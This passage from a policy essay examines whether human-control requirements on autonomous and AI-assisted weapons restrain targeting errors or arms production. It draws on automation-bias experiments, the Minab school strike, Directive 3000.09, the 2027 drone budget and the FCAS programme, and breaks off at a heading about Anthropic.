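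Learning software creates another difficulty because a weapon may behave differently after it passes its review. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to cyber weapons, which also change over time, for guidance on when a learning system needs a fresh review. In Geneva, Britain raised the related problem that the draft appeared to require checking whether a modification complied with the law, rather than whether an army could still use the modified weapon lawfully. A small update could comply with the law itself but make the weapon mistake buses for armoured vehicles, so that an army could no longer use it lawfully.

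The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, so the duty does not bind them, though the American military reviews its weapons under its own policy. Turkey objected in September to wording taken from Article 36, and later accepted the report on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Changing "should" to "must" in the Geneva text therefore made the wording on legal reviews firmer without adding a duty for countries like Turkey. The duty also falls on states, not directly on companies, so a firm that develops the munition with its own money for export might not face a review until a foreign ministry wants to buy it.

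### The Pentagon's two approvals

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons can stop a lawful weapon before it is built, which no version of the Geneva text would have done. Under the January 2023 revision, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. For the later approval to field it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

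At the first approval, officials check that the design will allow commanders and operators to exercise the "appropriate" human judgement the directive requires. The weapon must be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended, or to stop or seek further instructions. This approval also requires a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Before fielding, officials look for evidence that the weapon works as designed.

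Pentagon officials may reject a munition that has lawful uses, for example because its operators could not understand what it was doing, even though the Geneva manufacturing clause would have allowed the munition. A firm that hopes to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a reason to think about human judgement when it designs a weapon.

Weapons with no autonomous mode do not need this senior review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The munition would need both approvals unless the firm removed its autonomous mode.

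The directive also leaves much to the department's own judgement. "Appropriate" is not a measurable standard, and the officials who apply it work for the department seeking the weapon. They decide whether the Pentagon may develop and field a type of weapon, but not how many it should order. The directive gives them no say over what the company builds for other customers.

The first approval is also less useful when a company develops a weapon privately, because formal development is a stage in the Pentagon's own acquisition process. A firm that offers the Pentagon a finished munition has already chosen its sensors, trained its software and perhaps built the factory. Officials can still refuse to field it, but by then the firm has investors to repay and a strong reason to look for another buyer.

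The directive is also easier to change than a treaty because it is a departmental policy. The US defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the Pentagon would not need their consent to weaken the rule.

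## Whether human approval restrains force in practice

The Geneva text, the campaigners' proposals and the Pentagon's directive all depend on people sometimes refusing a strike. If operators approve nearly everything the software suggests, a human control requirement protects very few civilians, and the main immediate benefit claimed for the incremental view disappears. Experiments give a rough idea of how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and recent wars show how much checking armies require.

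### Experiments on automation bias

Early research on automation bias mostly used small American samples and rarely looked at military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

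Participants who received advice switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance of switching was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants had also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to almost any adviser.

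In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, cadets followed the algorithm about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18 percent.

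Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the trials counted seem to include those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an algorithm advising in four ninths of the rounds, there should be about 524 trials whether or not the first answer was right, close to the published total of 516.

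The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but the test was easier than war in several ways. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate, so an accurate targeting system may get less scrutiny than this one did. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

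Expertise seems to reduce automation bias outside the military too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four used specialists doing their usual kind of task. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. A targeting officer has the expertise but may have little incentive to slow down if superiors mainly count strikes.

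### The Patriot shootdowns and Gaza

The Patriot missile system twice shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the British defence ministry among other sources, attribute this partly to failures in its automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. The crews also relied too heavily on the machine, but they were following an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. More attentive crews might have helped, but whoever set that practice had made crews less likely to pay attention.

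Israel's use of software to suggest targets in Gaza is well documented, but how carefully people checked the suggestions is contested. One program, Lavender, reportedly listed 37,000 potential targets at one stage, based on their apparent links to Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who told the Guardian they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

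The Israeli military replied in 2024 that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation and say the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

Even if the anonymous source was right that each target got only 20 seconds, the workload does not explain why. The source described approving dozens of targets a day, and 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. Unless other duties filled the day, there was time to check more carefully. Whether or not the source was right, commanders had decided how much certainty was enough, and an operator could approve every target honestly under a standard that was far too low.

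### The school in Minab

Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the United States relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the data company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in its 2026 war with Iran. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*).

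On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but fragments from the site matched a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks.

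The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The Decoder reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database.

People disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who built and reviewed the target lists before the strike. Albergotti (2026) reports their account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* and adds that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster.

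In July, three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

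The July report, in which commanders ignored warnings, does not fit easily with the September report, in which staff waited for warnings that never came. The two reports may concern different people or different databases. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If the September account is right, the staff made an error of omission, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not measure.

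Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision in the Minab strike. If so, the strike would have satisfied any rule that required only human approval.

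American forces made deadly targeting mistakes before this war too. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, although supporters of AI targeting hope that better software will prevent such mistakes. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes used Maven, so it is hard to say more about its effect.

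Shabibi also describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but by this account people misjudged who was in it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm labourers were killed and a third man lost an arm. The American military rejected the survivor's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

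In some cases even the military may be unable to tell whether AI contributed to a strike. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without records of AI use, commanders can't compare strikes that used it with those that didn't, so a claim that the software saves civilians is very hard to test.

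### Drones that lose contact in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a drone pilot may choose a target carefully and then lose the ability to stop or redirect the attack. With terminal guidance, the pilot steers the drone by video and marks a target, and software follows the target's image. If jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack on its own. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the particular object it will hit.

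If such a drone loses contact 500 metres from a lorry while flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it will reach the lorry in 18 seconds. The pilot cannot call it off in that time, even if a family walks past. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and a shell may be in the air for longer. A short loss of contact therefore leaves armies with about as much control as they have over artillery, provided that the software stays on the right target.

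The tracking software could instead switch to a similar vehicle nearby, and the pilot may never find out, since losing the link usually means losing the video. Even a high hit rate wouldn't show what the drones hit when they missed. Makers could also extend the software's role from following a marked vehicle to finding another one when the first disappears. The drone would then be choosing its own target, which makes it an autonomous weapon, though the pilot's controls might look the same.

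A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The technical failures are quite different, but in both cases the person's decision is only as good as the information they have at the time.

### How many targets one operator can check

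Suppose an operator has to make five checks before approving a strike on a building. The times below are rough assumptions and probably optimistic.

| Check | Seconds needed | Running total | Most targets per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does the image match the type of target? | 10 | 10 | 360 |
| How old is the intelligence? | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Does a recent image show any changes? | 90 | 120 | 30 |
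| Do maps or websites suggest civilians use it? | 180 | 300 | 12 |
| Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | 300 | 600 | 6 |

The Israeli source described a pace of 20 seconds per target. At that pace, an operator could approve 180 targets an hour but complete only the first check. Schwarz and Renic give a figure of 45 seconds per target for Project Maven, which is enough time to notice that the intelligence is ten years old but not to compare it with a recent image.

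The Independent reports that the former head of the US geospatial intelligence agency said Maven could make 1,000 recommendations in an hour. At that rate, one operator reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Completing all five checks on every recommendation would take 167 operators.

But armies carry out far fewer strikes than the software can recommend. Reviewing each of the 13,000 targets in Iran for ten minutes would take 2,167 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts for 38 days. The first day's 1,000 targets would take 21 people one shift. Real reviews also involve lawyers and weapons specialists, and a missile launcher that has just left its tunnel may be gone in ten minutes. The school, however, had been in the same place for years, and the list that included it was compiled before the war, so there was time to check it.

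Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one American unit, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A small fraction of the labour saved would be enough to do a lot of checking.

An operator of the hypothetical loitering munition has less time. If one operator supervises 20 munitions in approval mode and each munition finds a match every ten minutes, the operator receives 120 images per hour, or one every 30 seconds. The operator can't search for other evidence in that time, and a tank may drive away before the operator decides.

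But even hurried approval may be worth having. If the munition again searched among 2 tanks and 98 tractors with software that is 95 percent accurate, about 72 of every 100 matches would be tractors. In autonomous mode it would strike all 72. An operator who followed wrong advice 8 percent of the time, as the cadets did, would approve strikes on about six of them. A tired operator looking at blurred images would do worse, but would have to be very careless to hit as many tractors as autonomous mode.

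### What training, pace limits and design can repair

Training probably helps, but the West Point results don't prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The nine-country study also suggests that a short introductory course could backfire, since people with a little knowledge of AI switched most often.

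The most useful training would teach operators when a particular system fails. American officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape quickly, according to The Independent. This is a problem for proposals that would permit autonomous weapons mainly in deserts on the grounds that few civilians live there. Training can't make up for missing information. Albergotti explains that a reviewer in the Minab case who had only outdated images had little reason to doubt the target.

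A pace limit would cap how many targets one person may approve in an hour. It would be easy to audit, because the software can record when each target appeared and when somebody approved it. But an operator given ten minutes for a target could still approve it without thinking. The cap should exclude incoming missiles, because operators can't wait ten minutes to respond to them.

The interface can require operators to use the time they have to make their own assessment. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that a person may have every means of control but no obligation to use it. He suggests an interface that withholds approval until the operator has confirmed from other sources that no civilians are near the target. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that designs work best when they make people verify the machine's output independently,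 whereas simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The software could also hide its suggestion until the operator has made a judgement, much as the aircraft experiment did.

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the known failure, but they could make errors of omission more likely. If staff already relied on Maven to flag old data, they now have more reason to do so, and they may miss errors that the new software doesn't detect.

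Better warnings also do little good if commanders can ignore them, as CNN's sources say they did. The system could withhold a target until someone had renewed the intelligence and signed for it. A commander in a hurry might order staff to sign anyway, but that order would at least leave a record.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. Militaries can fix both problems without a breakthrough in AI by requiring these tools in their contracts and recording what the weapons hit.

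### Whether control was impossible or never required

The experience of Patriot crews gives some support to Schwarz's doubt that people can exercise morally adequate control over such systems. If a missile may arrive within moments, crews cannot deliberate carefully, however well the screen is designed. Earlier decisions about which settings to use and where to operate the system then matter more than the final approval.

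The Minab and Gaza cases, however, suggest that armies had much more control available than they required their staff to use. At Minab, somebody had noticed the school years earlier, recent images existed, and the check would have taken minutes. In Gaza, the limit of 20 seconds per target, if the source was right, seems to have been more a matter of policy than necessity.

International humanitarian law already required more than this. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the United States had to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, "which it clearly did not do in this case". That duty did not prevent the strike, which is a problem for the view that existing law is enough. But a new duty might not have prevented it either, if the same commanders decided what it required. A rule that reviewers must see an image less than a month old would leave much less to commanders' judgement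 than a rule about feasible precautions or context-appropriate control.

The Geneva text would probably not have covered the strike, because Maven only recommends targets, which people then attack with ordinary weapons. Sharkey's stricter standard would have covered it. To prevent another strike like the one in Minab, states would have to extend control requirements to decision-support systems, and Russia and the United States would presumably object to that even more.

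Armies also have reasons not to require careful checks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that they deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Pentagon investigators listed staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). This fits the structural critics' expectation that the institutions that want more strikes will also decide how much control is enough. But seven extra reviewers would cost next to nothing compared with 13,000 strikes, so a government could require proper checks without giving up the campaign. Such checks would probably have saved the school, and most of the other strikes would have gone ahead unchanged.

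## Whether control requirements slow or license production

Checking targets properly costs little compared with a war, so a duty to do it would give governments little reason to buy fewer weapons. Control requirements might still affect production in other ways, and there are three main hypotheses:

1. **Slowing.** Firms have to redesign weapons, ministries refuse some of them, and armies have less use for the rest.
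2. **Licensing.** A weapon that meets the standard is easier to defend in parliament, finance and sell, so firms make more of them.
3. **No measurable effect.** Wars, budgets and technology determine how much firms produce, and any effect of the requirement is too small to detect.

Supporters of the incremental view hope for the first. The second is the strong form of the structural critique, and the third is close to its weak form.

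### What would count as evidence

Supporting the slowing hypothesis requires evidence that a ministry cancelled, delayed or changed a weapon because people could not control it well enough, and that output fell, since a redesigned weapon may sell just as well as the original. The best evidence for the licensing hypothesis would be a case in which a parliament rejected a purchase, then voted for it after learning that a human would approve every strike. If control requirements have no measurable effect, spending should grow about as fast under strict rules as under loose ones, at least among countries that face similar threats.

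A requirement can also slow and license production at the same time. Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend on the hypothetical loitering munition, which costs $50,000, so it can buy 2,000. If a control requirement adds 5 percent to the price, for a better screen and a more secure radio link, the same money buys about 1,905. But if the minister can tell parliament that the munition meets an international standard, and parliament raises the budget by 10 percent, the ministry can buy about 2,095, or 95 more than it could have bought without the requirement.

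No binding international control requirement exists, so nobody can yet observe how one would affect production. National policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 are the closest substitute. But a government may write such a policy because it already plans to build the weapons. Spending would then rise after the policy even if the policy had no effect or slowed production slightly. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have also given armies strong reasons to buy drones, regardless of the rules.

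Some effects of control requirements leave no trace. If engineers drop an autonomous mode at their first meeting because they expect officials to reject it, journalists will find no cancelled programme. It is equally hard to identify a purchase that would have failed without a reassuring sentence about human control. Budgets don't help much, because they rarely separate weapons that can select their own targets from drones that a pilot steers.

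### The American budget request for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, as part of its fiscal year 2027 budget. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's secondary name) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the initiative as a multi-year investment with five parts. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of a strict control requirement on each part.

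| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | Likely effect of a strict control requirement |
|---|---:|---|
| Buying unmanned systems and signalling demand to industry | 16.9 | Fewer purchases of weapons that armies want mainly for their autonomous mode |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Little, if the rule exempts defence against incoming weapons |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 | Almost none, since this pays for leased sites, containers and transport |
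| Software that lets systems work together | 4.5 | Redesigned interfaces and limits on what commanders can delegate |
| Operators, planners and exercises | 4.3 | Higher spending, because more people would have to supervise |

A strict requirement would mainly affect the purchases and the software, which together make up about $21 billion, or 40 percent of the total. Even that figure is probably too high, because the purchases include vehicles and vessels that may carry no weapons.

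The growth is also smaller than it first appears. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests and integrates autonomous systems. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and could get up to $54.6 billion in 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. But the Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, plus $3.1 billion for defence against drones. Without counter-drone money, the 2027 request is $39.2 billion, about three times the 2026 figure. Without logistics as well, it is $25.7 billion, nearly double the 2026 figure. These ratios are rough because the categories do not match exactly and some autonomous aircraft appear elsewhere in the 2027 request.

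Congress may never provide most of this money. As of 3 September, the $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The regular request for the group was only $1.0 billion. Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reported that in June, senators who control regular spending had already cast doubt on another such bill. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

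The objections in Congress show more clearly than the totals what legislators were worried about. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, objected to the procedure, telling Air Force officials that priority needs belonged in the base budget or a supplemental request. Both chambers' defence authorisation bills and the House spending bill would provide the regular $1.0 billion in full. A clause in the Senate's authorisation bill would hold back some of the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress required in earlier years. But the same clause would restrict the defence secretary's travel money, so it looks more like general pressure to deliver the reports than a judgement on autonomous weapons.

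The Pentagon did not rely on human control to justify the request either. Its published description of Drone Dominance cites lessons from recent conflicts and the need to buy small drones in large numbers, including one-way attack drones. It mentions "control layers" and "intent-based tasking", but no human role in approving strikes. At the April briefing, a general pointed to what cheap drones had achieved in Ukraine.

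This omission counts somewhat against the licensing hypothesis, since officials who needed human control to justify the purchases would presumably have mentioned it when asking for so much money. But a budget summary is an odd place to discuss targeting, and members of Congress may take the Pentagon's directive for granted. The directive could therefore make the purchases more acceptable even if nobody mentions it.

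The effect of a control requirement would be very hard to find in these figures. If a requirement made unmanned systems 5 percent more expensive, the planned $16.9 billion purchase would cost about $840 million more. The $53.6 billion that depends on the reconciliation bill is more than 60 times that increase.

It is also unclear what the Pentagon would do with money it did not spend on drones. In June its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if the bill failed, the department would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for "low-cost autonomous weapons", according to *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). Conversely, if a control requirement made autonomous weapons less attractive, the department might buy more crewed jets and ordinary missiles. Someone worried specifically about autonomous weapons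 could call that a success, but WILPF, which objects to the arms industry as a whole, would have gained very little.

### How a European fighter programme redefined control

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) shows in more detail how a producer talks about control. France, Germany and Spain planned a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a "combat cloud" that would link them and use AI to support decisions. In 2019 Airbus and a German research institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, set up a working group on the responsible use of this technology. They brought in German ministries, academics, think tanks and church institutions.

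Jens Hälterlein, a researcher at Paderborn University, studied the documents on the group's website for a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). He found that hardly any questioned whether to develop autonomous weapons. The documents presented a high degree of automation as inevitable, because without it the system would be too slow against future opponents. They also promised a "European way" that would keep an informed and accountable human in control.

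The documents reconcile automation with control partly by changing what control means. Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's lead scientist, understands meaningful human control as requiring the pilot to take part in every process or constantly monitor it. He prefers "accountable responsibility", which requires the system's design to guarantee that an identifiable person is always responsible. He thinks AI helps meet this standard by sorting the data and giving that person a clearer picture of the battle. Hälterlein concludes that, on this account, more automation means more human control.

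Koch's idea has some merit, since a pilot with a well-designed map probably understands a battle better than one who has to interpret raw radar signals. Koch also wants operators to make considered decisions. To achieve this, he relies on training in *Innere Führung*, the German army's philosophy that soldiers should take moral responsibility for their own actions, and on software that builds in ethical rules and explains its results. But a person can be responsible for a strike without having had a real chance to judge it, so much depends on whether the training and the software work.

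The working group has a demonstrator that simulates a mission to destroy enemy air defences. On one screen from 2021, the software identifies a vehicle as a Russian Pantsir air defence system with 83 percent probability. It outlines the gun and the radar and shows green ticks for the rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click to review or investigate the target.

Hälterlein argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If operators investigate every target, they lose the speed that justified the automation, and if they don't, they have to trust the software. Outlining a radar does not explain how the software recognised it as a radar. Even if the 83 percent is accurate, about one in six vehicles with that score would be something else.

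The scene on the screen is also unusually simple, with only two vehicles. On a busy street, the software might have to hide the less likely targets so that the operator could keep up. Somebody has to choose the cut-off. With a low cut-off, the software highlights more civilian vehicles, and with a high one, it misses more real targets. Whoever chooses the cut-off makes part of the decision, but the operator will have to answer for it.

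Hälterlein thinks the project puts responsibility on individual soldiers when it should place binding limits on the weapons. This arrangement would suit a manufacturer, since the soldier takes the blame for a mistaken strike and the firm can go on selling the system. It is also a good example of how those who build a weapon can influence what counts as control, a claim the structural critique depends on.

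But the same documents show that engineers took some of the drawbacks of control seriously. In a 2021 white paper, a group of Airbus engineers acknowledged a trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency. They tested several possible uses of AI against a checklist of 131 questions from a European Commission expert group and concluded that FCAS needed meaningful human control at its main design points. They wanted the degree of control to vary with the mission and the rules of engagement. This might have made the system slower, but they did not suggest that anyone refuse to build it.

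Hälterlein's study cannot show that the language of responsibility brought in any money. He analysed how the group justified the project, not how governments decided to fund it, and he warns that individual documents do not necessarily represent all the members. The working group was also purely German, so France and Spain are unlikely to have joined the programme because of it. If the language helped to win political support anywhere, it was probably in Germany.

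### What became of the programme

On 8 June 2026 German officials said that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to drop their countries' €100 billion joint fighter, according to Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The project had been deadlocked for months. One dispute was over which company would control the project, Airbus or its French partner Dassault, not over human control of weapons. The two countries also needed different aircraft, because Germany had no use for a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

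The rest of FCAS is supposed to continue. A German official described it as a "nervous system" connecting aircraft, drones and other components (AFP, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). The governments have given up the joint crewed aircraft and kept the network, where planners wanted to put AI decision support. Merz had openly questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense for Germany. Concern about human control does not seem to have had much influence on which part survived.

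Two days after the announcement, Airbus and seven other firms were preparing to replace the lost work by launching an alliance called Team Gen 6 to build a new fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026 and that the German and Spanish companies wanted public spending on a new fighter to continue. Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* describes Airbus as still pressing the two governments for a decision.

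Structural critics would largely expect this of firms that depend on a large weapons programme. But when the head of Airbus's defence division publicly promoted the new alliance, he cited its expertise, technology and capacity, even though Airbus had helped to found the working group on responsible technology. His appeal was for a crewed fighter, though, so he had less need to reassure anyone about human control than he would have had with an autonomous drone.

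### Kakko's case for control as an enabler

Critics usually present licensing as a danger, but *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) presents something similar as an advantage. Kakko wrote the report as an intern at SaferGlobe, a Finnish think tank, to help states in Geneva get past their arguments over terminology.

Kakko argues that meaningful human control and autonomous weapons are compatible, because people can exercise control further up the chain of command, when they decide whether to activate a weapon. An early requirement would encourage firms to build control into their products. To legitimise the weapons, states would need to show that they were safe, and if the weapons performed well, the public would probably accept more risk over time. Kakko therefore expects that a requirement would not hamper the development of autonomous weapons and "might even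 enable" their use.

This could make a treaty more attractive to governments with large arms industries. It also gives structural critics a clear account, from a supporter of the requirement, of how licensing might work. But Kakko reviewed existing literature and collected no data on production, so the account is a prediction about what firms and voters would do.

The same requirement could also block some weapons. The European Parliament has said that states should use lethal autonomous weapons only as a last resort and under strict human control. Kakko points out that an army can use a weapon as a last resort only if somebody has already developed it. An exception for emergencies could therefore justify building weapons that nobody controls, and a requirement without exceptions would remove that justification.

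Kakko also warns that a rule covering only autonomous weapons would give developers a reason to classify AI-assisted weapons as something else. If the maker of the hypothetical munition sold it with only the approval mode, official figures might show fewer autonomous weapons even though the factory made just as many munitions. Anyone testing whether control requirements slow production would have to count both autonomous and approval-only munitions.

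Kakko's most concrete example comes from taxation rather than weapons. Finland's tax administration made about 120,000 decisions a year without any human involvement, apart from the people filing their taxes. Some people had to pay twice or received mistaken threats of a tax increase. The country's deputy ombudsman ruled that the procedure violated the constitution, partly because the law required a named contact person for each decision and the only contact available knew nothing about the details.

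A demand for human involvement can therefore obstruct automation. In this case, an independent official could examine the system and rule against it. People whom a targeting system might wrongly identify have no comparable official to complain to, and under most proposals for autonomous weapons, the state that wants the weapon also judges whether people can control it.

### Delays that had other causes

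The British missile Brimstone was redesigned to let a person select the target. Pilots were then allowed to fire it in Afghanistan, where they could not use the original version. This made the missile more useful and could easily have led to more orders, so the redesign is weak evidence that control requirements reduce output.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into trouble, but apparently not because of control requirements. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to field huge numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025 it was struggling, and late that year the Pentagon dissolved it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) attributes its troubles to congressional criticism of slow progress, inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home in the department.

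The Pentagon's approval rules might have contributed to Replicator's slow progress even though the article doesn't mention them. But the department responded by asking for far more money for Replicator's successor. Officials who thought control rules were the main obstacle would probably have changed the rules first.

Even a few months' delay could matter for drones. At the April briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that drones now evolve in weeks rather than years, so one could be out of date by the time senior officials finish reviewing it. The Pentagon could help settle whether reviews slow production by publishing how long each one took, how many weapons officials sent back, and whether they did so because of concerns about human judgement, safety or something else. It could do this without revealing how any particular weapon works.

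### Which hypothesis fits best

The American and FCAS evidence moderately favours the view that existing control requirements have had no measurable effect on how much firms produce. Congressional procedure, unstable funding, industrial rivalry and demand from recent wars explain most of the changes in spending, and concerns about human control rarely appear among the stated reasons. This supports the structural critics' weaker claim, that such rules leave production largely unchanged.

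Their strong claim has less support. Koch's "accountable responsibility" shows how people working on a weapon can redefine control to suit it, and Kakko plausibly explains how this could make the weapon more acceptable. Neither identifies a purchase that depended on such a redefinition. The slowing hypothesis has a similar gap, because Brimstone's redesign did not demonstrably reduce the number of missiles.

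These examples all involve fairly loose requirements, mostly policies that governments wrote for themselves. A strict rule against autonomous strikes near civilians could remove much of the demand for the hypothetical munition, and neither the American budget nor the history of FCAS shows otherwise. These programmes are also weak evidence about China, or about Ukraine, where an army fighting for survival may buy whatever works. A comparison of two countries that faced the same threat, only one of which had adopted a strict rule, would be more informative. Researchers could see whether the country with the rule bought fewer munitions or the same number without an autonomous mode.

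## Whether suppliers can set the terms

The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva text are rules that governments write for themselves. A supplier can also impose a control requirement, by refusing military work or by selling with conditions. It can do this without a treaty, but it may lose the customer to a firm with looser conditions.

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, which later grew into the targeting system American forces used in Iran. After thousands of employees signed a letter against the work and some resigned, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, though it stayed open to other military work. Palantir and other firms carried on with Maven, and Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

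### What Anthropic would and would not sell

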